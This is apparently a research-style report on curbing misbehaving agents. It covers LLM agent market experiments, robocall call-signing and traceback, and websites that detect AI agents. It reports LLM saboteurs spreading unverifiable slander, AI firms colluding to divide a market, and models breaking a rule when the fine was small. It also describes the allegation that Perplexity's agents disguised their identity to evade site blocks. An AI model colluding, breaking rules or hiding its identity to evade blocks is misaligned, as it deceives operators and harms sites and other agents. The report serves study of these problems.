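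The court's prices should not have put off a victim with good evidence. If q is the chance that the court upholds a complaint, the victim can expect to gain

3q − 1 − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 3,

which is positive when q is above 0.6. The court decided cases from a public ledger of trades, so a genuine victim had good reason to expect to win.

Free-riding leads to too little punishment, so it also cannot explain why both markets did worse than the one without added rules. If nobody had used the sanctions, traders would have lost nothing by having them. Each unit spent on a sanction destroys 4 units of utility, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. For sanctions to account for the whole shortfall in the first 50 rounds, the 18 agents would have had to spend about 580 units punishing one another, or nearly 12 per round. Alternatively, the agents may have traded less when they knew that others could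 punish them. Ng and Shen give no count of sanctions or complaints that would settle the question.

Contracts failed for a different reason. Each one took several steps, and honest traders gained little from a penalty for something they would not have done anyway. Agents drew up 4,817 contracts, but rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, one side broke 708, or 21 per cent.

### What mediation cost and what it missed

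Using the mediator was free, while sanctions and complaints cost money, so Ng and Shen's comparison of prevention with punishment is partly a comparison of free services with paid ones. Their trade figures give a rough idea of how much a fee would have mattered. Traders completed 8,330 exchanges under mediation and sent 57.8 per cent of them through the mediator. If all of those were between honest traders, each trader used it about 535 times. A fee of 0.65 per use, about a third of the 2 units that a trader earns from an ordinary exchange, would then have cancelled mediation's lead of 347 over the market without added rules.

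Mediation protects only traders who use it properly. Before trading began, the agents proposed designs for the mediator and voted on them. A design specifies what happens when both sides hand a trade to the mediator and when only one does. Cancelling the trade when only one side hands it over protects that trader from a partner who refuses to use the mediator.

Ng and Shen then tried to break the system with saboteurs that used DeepSeek-V3 to write messages and to vote on the mediator's design. They improved the saboteurs' instructions over six versions, but the saboteurs still stole automatically in every direct trade, so this test could not show deterrence either. Most versions did little harm, because honest traders could check false accusations against the ledger. In the most successful version, the saboteurs cited a real trade and added a claim about motive that nobody could check, such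 as saying that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They sent 1,099 of these messages, along with 766 offers meant to waste honest traders' goods and attention.

Under this attack, trades between honest agents in rounds 51 to 100 fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Total utility fell by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350, though honest traders still gained in every round. The figure is uncertain because it is the worst of six single runs. But the attack clearly shows displacement. The mediator blocked theft, so the saboteurs turned to slander, which neither the mediator nor the ledger could stop.

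### Reputation and the power to leave

Public reputation on its own ranked below the market without added rules, but reputation combined with cutting links came second. One weakness of reputation scores is how slowly they change. Each trade moves a trader's score a tenth of the way towards 1 for an honest exchange or 0 for a theft. A newly arrived cheat starts with a perfect 1.0 and still has 0.59 after five thefts in a row. Cutting links lets a trader act on what it learns by replacing a bad neighbour with a better one.

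The idea came from *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent assesses its partner in writing, scores it from −1 to 1 and decides whether to stay connected. The agent also assesses its own reputation and can gossip about others. Ren and colleagues ran five tests in each of three situations, using 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some inclined to help the group and others selfish. The table shows the share of cooperative choices at the end.

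| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Voluntary energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Unlike Ng and Shen's cheats, these agents could change their behaviour, and many did. In the energy-saving programme, each agent decided for itself whether to take part, so isolating selfish agents could not by itself have raised participation from 19 to 85 per cent. Agents may have joined because they feared exclusion, or because RepuNet repeatedly prompts them to think about how others see them. We can't tell which mattered, because Ren and colleagues never removed link-cutting alone. Gossip seems to have mattered little, and about 90 per cent of it was praise, which does not warn anyone about a cheat.

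Reputation had much less effect in an experiment where agents could not choose their partners. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, one of them in two settings, in four games where each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. They scaled the results from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). They also simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever models earned most.

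| Rules | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own histories | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with the histories of partners' past partners too | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the reputation games, each player met a randomly chosen partner every round. It could see whether the partner had cheated before, but could respond to a cheat only by defecting as well. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. Many also defected in their first round, so bad reputations spread quickly. Models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record brought little reward.

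Reputation worked better when agents could leave bad partners, both in Ng and Shen's market and in this comparison with RepuNet. The evidence is only suggestive, because RepuNet and *CoopEval* also used different models, games and instructions.

### Do model agents respond to expected sanctions?

Contracts in *CoopEval* come close to a perfectly enforced fine. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore gains a player 1, whatever the other does. If a contract makes a defector pay the other player more than 1, cooperating becomes the better choice. In Becker's condition, p is 1 and F is larger than g. The models proposed such contracts, accepted them and then mostly cooperated. Because contracts can also reward cooperation, this is evidence that models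 respond to incentives in general, rather than to punishment in particular.

Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts did better than mediation, the reverse of Ng and Shen's result. They attribute this to two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to use the mediator. Their players also voted on a single contract for the whole game, while Ng and Shen's traders negotiated a separate one for each deal. So punishment can match or beat prevention when it is automatic and easy to arrange.

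The best evidence for fines comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), whose regulator Ng and Shen adapted. Two AI firms repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. Without communicating, they often divided the market, with each firm dominating one product. In 90 runs under each set of rules, severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without regulation, 44 per cent with a written ban, and 5.6 per cent when a program monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions.

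Suspension can explain little of that fall, because the program used it only 12 times. It issued 427 fines, which took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit. The firms also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover it, which may have helped as much as the fines. Detection was far more likely than in most real markets, since the program could see every firm's output. The researchers measured collusion with the same kinds of figures that triggered the penalties, so firms could have learned to keep those figures low without competing much harder.

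A weak fine can make matters worse. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 models to choose a supplier of printer toner. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

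| Model | Firm rule, no fine mentioned | Firm rule, unlikely $2,400 fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | Described as optional, likely $7,200 fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 96% | 84% | 72% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |

Seven of the 12 models obeyed a firm rule less often when told of the small fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. A $2,400 fine that may never come is cheaper than obeying. But Gemini 3 Flash usually ignored a likely fine of three times the saving when the rule was described as optional, so it was not simply calculating costs. Mistral Small and Nemotron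 behaved more as deterrence theory predicts, although the wording of the rule changed along with the fine.

Punishment by other agents has had less effect than penalties built into the rules. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* describes a game where four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the group gets back 1.6 but the contributor loses 0.6. In one version, players can afterwards pay 1 token to take 3 away from another player.

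Punishing a free-rider can be worthwhile if it leads the free-rider to contribute. Keeping all 20 tokens gains a player 12, and the others can take that gain away by spending 4 between them. If the free-rider then contributes everything, each of the others earns 8 more in the next round. One player could pay the whole 4 and still come out ahead, although it would be better off if another player paid. If the free-rider does not change its behaviour, the 4 tokens are wasted.

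In experiments with people, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that when six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model had that option, contributions fell slightly at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the models tended to punish the most generous players, which gave everyone a reason to contribute less. The largest model punished stingy players more, but its contributions fell by half a token. Some punishments may be missing from the data, because the software recorded a zero whenever it could not read a reply.

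These were fairly small models, and small models often fail to adjust when payoffs change. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 models in a game where one player offers another a share of 100 points. In one version, the second player received 40 points for rejecting the offer, so it should have rejected any offer of less than 40. Only the one model trained to reason set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. Two others moved their minimums in the wrong direction.

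Model agents can therefore respond to expected sanctions, but not reliably. They responded most strongly when the rules announced a large, nearly certain penalty and applied it automatically. Small fines sometimes encouraged violations, and some agents, such as Anchor in the town Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated, seem not to respond at all. An operator would have to test how its own model responds, and a stranger dealing with that operator's agent usually cannot test it.

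### When exclusion does better than fines

Suppose a cheat tries to steal once a round for 150 rounds, as a member of Ng and Shen's first wave could have done. Banning it after three thefts prevents the other 147. Fines would have to cut its thefts by 98 per cent to match that. If some agents ignore fines, banning quickly becomes the better protection, provided that the cheat cannot return under a new name.

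In a market, each trader can refuse to deal with a known thief without anyone's permission, which helps to explain why even the market without added rules survived. Such refusals don't protect a shared resource. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, simulated four agents drawing on a common resource, such as a fish stock. With GPT-4.1-mini, the resource lasted all 12 rounds when every agent cooperated, but only 5.2 rounds on average when one did not. The other three could refuse to deal with the overfisher, but it would go on fishing. To stop it, they would need an authority that could take away its access or block catches above a limit.

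If a trader cheats only occasionally and responds to penalties, fining it preserves the honest trades that a ban would lose. Fines are also easier to reverse after a mistake, and mistakes are a particular danger when agents exclude one another because of rumours. Ng and Shen's most successful saboteurs cut trade between honest agents by more than a quarter just by spreading suspicion and wasting their time. They attacked only the market with mediation, where two wary traders could still exchange goods safely. In a market that relied on cutting links, the same messages might have persuaded honest traders to exclude each other.

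## Robocalls: signed calls, tracebacks and blocked phone companies

A ban protects others only if the offender cannot return under a new name. The US telephone network has been a large test of this since 2021. Phone companies must sign calls, help to trace suspicious ones and refuse traffic from companies that the regulator has removed from a public database. Complaints about robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice) fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2024, then rose by almost half in 2025. Refusing traffic cut one very large robocall campaign by 80 per cent within a day, while several callers have not paid their fines.

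### How a call gets a false number

Caller ID shows whatever number the calling side supplied. Callers with internet phone software can often enter a number other than their own, which is called spoofing, and phone companies traditionally passed the number on without checking it. Spoofing has lawful uses, such as showing a firm's main number instead of an employee's line. US law forbids it when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value.

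Robocalls are also very cheap. Wholesale calls to American mobile phones cost less than a penny a minute, according to the *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies. Many companies bill in six-second units, so a million calls to people who hang up immediately cost the caller less than $1,000.

### What phone companies sign

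Since 30 June 2021, most phone companies have had to use a signing scheme called STIR/SHAKEN on the parts of their networks that run on internet technology. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The company where the call starts decides how much it knows about the caller and the caller's right to the number. It expresses this as a level: A, B or C.
2. It signs a small file that contains the number, the level and its own name, and attaches the file to the message that sets up the call.
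3. Any companies in between pass the file along.
4. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with the signer's public key. It can use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

As with websites, the signer needs a certificate from an approved authority. There were 11 such authorities in April 2026, and an industry body sets the conditions for issuing and revoking certificates. 46 Labs' *Attestation Levels of Stir/Shaken calls* gives an example of each attestation level.

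| Level | What the signer has confirmed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Who the caller is, and that the caller may use the number | A subscriber calling from a registered line |
| B | Where the call started, but not the right to use the number | A phone behind an office switchboard |
| C | Only where the signer received the call | A call arriving from abroad |

A signature shows which company signed the call, but not who the caller is or whether the call is honest. According to Bird's *What is STIR/SHAKEN, and what are attestation levels A, B and C?*, each company sets its own test for A-level attestation. The FCC cites figures showing that calls from the ten companies that originated the most robocalls carried an A 89.4 per cent of the time. Some of those signatures may have been accurate, since a swindler with a properly assigned number has no need to spoof. Bercu (2025), in *Prepared Testimony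 of Joshua M. Bercu*, told Congress that some callers now rotate through thousands of real, assigned numbers and use each only once or twice.

### Following a call backwards

Investigators can trace a call even if nobody signed it, because each phone company knows which company handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group, which Bercu runs for the trade association USTelecom, conducts these traces with the FCC's approval. It starts with a suspicious call reported by a filtering service, a bank or the police. It asks the recipient's phone company where the call came from, then asks the company named in the answer the same question, and continues until it either hits a dead end or reaches the company where the call started, which can identify its customer.

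To trace a call, the FCC or another agency used to need a separate subpoena for every company on the call's route. Since January 2024, companies have had to answer traceback requests within 24 hours, and Bercu says traces that once took months now take hours or days. The average trace in 2024 had 4.9 steps, according to the Industry Traceback Group's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2025).

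Tracing often leads to a consequence, though usually a mild one. In 69 per cent of the traces completed in 2024, the originating company warned the caller or cut it off, down from 84 per cent in 2023. Seventy-seven companies each ignored at least three tracing requests. In about 7 per cent of completed traces, the phone company said someone had hacked its customer's account or equipment, so the trace led to another victim.

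The group can trace only a tiny sample of calls. It traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, while the call-blocking company YouMail put all robocalls that year, including legal ones, at 52.8 billion, according to Briefly's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. If the group had picked calls at random, each would have had a 1 in 14.6 million chance of selection. The chance of catching at least one call from a campaign of n calls would then have been

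1 − (1 − 1/14,600,000)ⁿ.

The chance is about 50 per cent for ten million calls and 0.07 per cent for 10,000. The real chances are higher because the group looks for suspicious calls, but it is still much more likely to catch a large campaign than a small one. A caller who targets a few hundred people with a convincing story therefore has less to fear.

### Refusing a company's calls

The FCC opened its Robocall Mitigation Database in 2021. In their entries, phone companies state whether they sign calls and how they keep illegal ones off their networks. The database held more than 11,000 entries in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies in the database, so once a company is removed, no other company may accept calls directly from it.

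In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their entries in the Robocall Mitigation Database or explain why they should stay in it. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 companies and gave other phone companies until 27 August to stop accepting their calls, according to *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*. A faulty entry does not prove that a company carried illegal calls, so the number of removals is a poor measure of how many robocallers lost access.

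The FCC can also order phone companies to refuse another company's traffic because of particular calls, but the procedure is slow. The FCC sends a notice, then issues an initial order and a final order, and the refusals begin 30 days after the final order. It sent Veriwave Telco a notice about "tax relief" robocalls on 4 April 2024, received no response, and issued the initial order on 8 July.

The FCC acted more forcefully against a campaign about car warranties, which had placed more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. It sent cease-and-desist letters and ordered every US phone company to act against the calls. Call volume fell by 80 per cent within 24 hours, according to *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026).

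The fall in calls is better evidence of incapacitation than of deterrence, at least for the callers, although Rupy, a lawyer who helped to develop the traceback group, presents it as evidence that enforcement deters robocallers. Phone companies can block calls within a day whether or not the caller fears punishment, and the FCC did not fine the callers until 2023. That September it referred them to the Justice Department, as it does when someone fails to pay. The order may well have deterred the phone companies, which stood to lose business if they kept carrying the calls.

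### The false Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid someone $150 to make the recording with AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the calls appeared to come from the mobile phone of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic Party chair who was helping run a write-in campaign for Biden.

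The displayed number led to Sullivan, who had nothing to do with the calls, so investigators needed to find out which company had put them on the network. By 6 February the FCC had identified Lingo Telecom as the apparent source and sent it a notice of suspected illegal traffic, a type of notice that relies on tracebacks as evidence. Lingo had signed the calls at level A, although the number did not belong to its customer. The signature still correctly identified Lingo as the signer, and it gave the FCC a separate case against the company. Lingo said it had followed the rules and helped agencies identify those responsible.

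| Party | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lingo | The FCC sought $2 million for the wrong signatures | Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million |
| Kramer | The FCC imposed a $6 million fine for spoofing in September 2024 | Kramer said he would not pay, and the FCC referred the case to the Justice Department in December 2024 |
| Kramer | New Hampshire brought 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate | A jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025 |

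Kramer admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), so his acquittal did not result from a failure to trace them. CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that his lawyers argued the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Tracing a call can prove who made it, but a jury still has to decide whether making it was the crime charged.

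Sullivan hoped that the swift response would deter others. Someone planning a similar call might instead conclude that investigators would find them but struggle to make them pay. Investigators may not even find the people behind less famous calls, since a campaign of a few thousand calls is normally a poor target for tracing.

The threat to Lingo was more credible. The FCC warned in its notice that other companies might have to refuse all of Lingo's traffic, which would have cost it far more than $1 million. Fines alone have a poor record. The FCC and the Justice Department collected none in 2024 under the main law on robocalls and spoofing. (Lingo settled under the separate rules on signing.) The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces telemarketing rules, has done better, collecting nearly $400 million since 2003.

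None of this could help the voters, because the FCC's notice came two weeks after the primary. Signing the calls more carefully would not have stopped them either, since calls signed at levels B and C still go through. Lingo could have prevented them by refusing to carry calls from a number its customer had no right to use.

### Did misuse fall?

Complaints are the best long-running measure. The table combines the FCC's figures with those in the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). The FTC's years end in September, so its 2021 figure mostly covers the months before call signing was required.

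| Year | False caller ID (FCC) | Robocalls and junk faxes (FCC) | Sales calls to Do Not Call numbers (FCC) | Robocalls (FTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 | – |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 | 3,427,949 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 | 1,844,210 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 | 1,157,748 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 | 1,099,229 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 1,601,611 |

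Complaints began falling before phone companies were required to sign calls. Robocall complaints to the FTC peaked at about 4.5 million in 2017 and had dropped to just under 4 million by the end of 2019, when Congress passed the law behind the signing rules. Complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls fell from about 193,000 in 2019 to 157,000 in 2020 (FCC, 2023).

The FCC's complaint categories provide weak evidence that signing helped. Between 2021 and 2024, complaints about false caller ID fell by 49 per cent, while the other two categories in the table fell by 28 and 25 per cent. In 2024 the other two rose, but complaints about false caller ID kept falling. We would expect this pattern if signing made spoofing harder without making unwanted calls much rarer. The evidence is weak because one complaint can count in several categories and people cannot always tell whether a number is false.

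Bercu told Congress in June 2025 that robocall complaints to the FTC had fallen by more than 70 per cent since the law passed. Based on the FTC's full-year figure, published six months later, the fall was about 60 per cent.

Counts of robocalls are less encouraging. YouMail counted between about 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, and 52.5 billion in 2025. These totals include wanted calls such as payment reminders, and scam robocalls in 2025 were about half their March 2021 peak, according to YouMail data cited by Bercu. In January 2026, robocalls of all kinds averaged 125.2 million a day, 18 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to Briefly's *Robocalls drop month-over-month and year-over-year in January*.

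These figures can't show what caused the changes, because signing, the database, faster tracing, better call-blocking and new lawsuits all arrived within a few years, and there is no similar network without them for comparison. The FTC credits its own enforcement, including lawsuits against internet phone companies, while Bercu credits the 2019 law. People also don't complain about scam calls that phone companies block before the phone rings, so fewer complaints may not mean that scammers are trying less.

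Some misuse has shifted to other methods. Bercu says fraud losses rose by 25 to 30 per cent in 2024 as criminals turned from mass robocalls to live calls aimed at particular people, often using stolen data. Some of these scams start outside the phone network. His group traced 1,408 live calls in 2024, up from 607 in 2023, partly because it decided to look for them.

### Ways around the system

Signatures travel only over internet-based networks, so a call can arrive unsigned if any part of its route uses older equipment. The traceback group could identify a signer on the route in only 70 per cent of its 2024 traces. In October 2025 the FCC proposed measures to speed up the replacement of older networks, a goal that the trade group INCOMPAS (2026) supports. In May 2026 the FCC also proposed banning companies from accepting unsigned calls over internet connections, and requiring companies in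 the middle of a route to sign unsigned calls they receive from older networks. These rules would make tracing easier, but a company in the middle usually knows only which company passed it the call.

Other companies sign when they shouldn't. The traceback group found about 75 cases in 2025 where a spoofed number carried an A, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. In about 1,000 traces, a company further along the route had supplied the A or B, and a few companies signed with revoked certificates. Phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, so they have a reason not to question them. Consumer advocates told the FCC that other companies kept accepting scam calls from SK Teleco after numerous tracebacks had identified it as the source.

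Excluding a small number of phone companies might greatly reduce illegal calls. In one analysis that the FCC cites, 25 companies accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls. The FCC already requires each company to choose the attestation level for its own calls and sign them with its own certificate. Its May 2026 proposals would set criteria for each level and require companies to stop serving any supplier likely to be a source of illegal calls.

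The harder problem is that excluded companies come back. An internet phone company needs little more than rented servers and a website. In 2024 the traceback group came across 275 companies it had never seen before, and in 2025 it found 30 or more a month. Bercu describes networks of shell companies that abandon a name once detected and reappear under another, sometimes that of a legitimate firm.

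The FCC has tried to make it harder for removed companies to return. Companies now have to renew their database entries by 1 March each year, and those it removed in August 2025 need its express approval to return. Under the May 2026 proposals, a phone company would have to collect a new supplier's physical address, the names of anyone who owns 10 per cent or more, and any recent investigations of its owners or managers. It would also have to ask whether another company had refused to serve the supplier. In July the FCC proposed further measures to keep removed companies out of the database, and Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that state attorneys general have since added suggestions. Even with these checks, a determined criminal could recruit someone with a clean record.

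Callers abroad are hard to punish, but the share of traces that end abroad fell from about 50 per cent in 2020 to under 10 per cent in 2025. Much of that fall may be due to phone companies disguising their location, because the figures rely on what they report. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

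Some foreign callers now use SIM boxes, devices inside the United States that make one large operation look like thousands of separate mobile phones. These calls can bypass the signature checks. But SIM boxes cost more than internet calling, and they usually need someone in the country to run them. Bercu considers the need for a local operator an advantage, because the police can arrest someone in the country, and most of the callers his group traces are criminals who are "not deterred by fines". Rupy cites a reported decline in SIM-box calls after the traceback group and the large mobile companies set up a joint task force against them.

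## Websites that identify and turn away AI agents

US phone companies refuse calls from any company the regulator has removed from its database. Websites have no such regulator, so each site decides which AI agents to serve. Some sites turn away agents that have caused harm, while others turn away agents in general. A blanket refusal gives harmless agents a reason to hide that they are agents, and a site cannot trace or selectively refuse an agent it does not recognise. Two disputes over the AI search company Perplexity show how this happens.

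### How a website recognises an agent

A site can combine several kinds of evidence, and each has a weakness.

| Evidence | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | Each request carries a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the program, such as ChatGPT-User | A program can give any name, including that of an ordinary browser |
| Network address | The operator publishes the internet addresses its agents use, and the site compares them with the sender's | The operator can rent other addresses |
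| Behaviour | The site looks for patterns that are rare in people, such as very fast clicks | Agents can imitate people, and the site sometimes blocks a real customer |
| Signature | The agent signs each request with a secret key | An agent that wants to hide can leave the signature out |

Many site owners also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists pages they ask some or all programs not to visit. A program that ignores the file still gets those pages unless the site blocks the program.

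Agents that run on a company's servers are easier to recognise than those that run on the user's own computer. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that an agent working inside a customer's browser may look exactly like the customer.

### One signed request

Web Bot Auth is a method for signing requests, so that a site does not have to take the sender's word for who it is. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. It applies an existing standard, HTTP message signatures, to automated programs. Suppose a shopping assistant run by assistant.example wants a product page from shop.example:

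1. The assistant's operator creates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. The assistant prepares its request and adds a line called Signature-Agent, which tells the shop where to find the directory.
3. It lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover, typically the shop's domain name and the Signature-Agent line. It adds the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key, then signs all of this with the secret key.
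4. The shop, or a security company working for it, fetches the directory and finds the right public key. It can keep a copy for later requests.
5. It checks the signature against the request it received and makes sure that the signature has not expired.
6. It decides whether to serve the assistant, limit it, charge it or refuse it.

The signer can also include a nonce, a single-use number, to stop anyone from reusing a copied signature. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on Nati Elimelech's site, Cloudflare does not check nonces but recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. If a signature covered only the parts in step 3, someone who obtained it could attach it to a different request to the same shop during that minute. They could not use it at another shop, because it covers the domain name.

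Like the signature on a phone call, the signature on an agent's web request identifies the company that signed it, not the person who gave the order. Reyzelman (2026) points out in *Intent, Not Identity* that an agent's identity is not enough for a site to decide whether to let it in. Anyone can register a domain and sign requests from it, so a valid signature from an unknown domain is little evidence that the sender is honest.

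### Few agents sign so far

Web Bot Auth was not yet a finished standard in autumn 2026. The IETF's working group had planned to submit specifications for approval by the end of April, but its draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), did not replace Meunier and Major's earlier proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), until August. It was still a draft in September.

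Companies have started using signed requests anyway. ChatGPT Agent already signed its requests in 2025, and Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites it protects. Meta began signing some requests from its personal assistant, Muse, around 12 October 2026. It did not announce the change, and few of Muse's requests are signed, according to data from the security company DataDome reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

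A site could safely reject unsigned requests made in Muse's name if all genuine Muse requests were signed. But most genuine requests are unsigned, so this rule would also turn away Muse's real users.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising some of its requests. Website owners had complained that Perplexity still read their pages after they had blocked the programs it openly identified as its own. Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had listed and used robots.txt files to tell all programs to stay out. It then asked Perplexity about the sites, and Perplexity's answers described their contents.

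Cloudflare said that when sites blocked the programs that identified themselves as Perplexity's, requests arrived under the name of an ordinary Chrome browser, from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It counted 3 to 6 million of these disguised requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers for many customers. It said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also argued that sites should treat its assistant like the user's browser, not like a crawler (a program that collects pages in bulk), because the assistant fetches a page when a user has asked about it.

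In its reply, Perplexity disputes how many requests it sent but does not explain how it could describe sites that were closed to all programs. The argument about users might answer this, since Cloudflare's testers were users asking a question. That argument might justify ignoring robots.txt, but not giving a false name, because an assistant can act for a user and still identify itself.

Signatures would not have settled who sent the disputed requests. A signature can prove that a company sent a request, but the company could also send requests without signing them. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the disguised traffic. Cloudflare sells bot protection, so it had a commercial interest in the dispute.

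### Amazon's case against Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is over purchases made through Perplexity's Comet browser, which includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next, as the appeals court explained in a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

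Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the barrier within 24 hours.

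Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity argued that its users were the ones accessing Amazon and called Amazon's demands bullying.

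In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking law or its Californian counterpart. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had ruled on the question before. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court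 Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision does not require Amazon to serve Comet, and Amazon may still try to block it. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and did not restrict Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

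Contract law may bind the customer who runs an agent but not the company that makes it. Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions of use, but the company may not have. If only the customer is bound, the penalty for an undeclared agent could fall on someone who can't control whether the agent declares itself.

### When hiding pays

OpenAI's experience shows that an agent can lose access to a website by identifying itself. ChatGPT's program for fetching live pages identifies itself as ChatGPT-User. By November 2025 Amazon had added a rule against that name, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Perplexity had declined to give Comet's assistant a name that Amazon could block, and after the appeals court's ruling no court order kept the assistant off Amazon's site.

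A simple model shows when an operator does better by identifying its agent. Let v be the value of getting into the site, a the chance that the site admits an identified agent, and b any extra benefit for identified agents, such as faster access. Let d be the chance that the site detects a hidden agent, and L the penalty if it does. Identifying the agent is better when

a(v + b) > (1 − d)v − dL.

The table uses invented figures, with v = 10 and d = 0.3.

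| What the site does | a | b | L | Value of identifying | Value of hiding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
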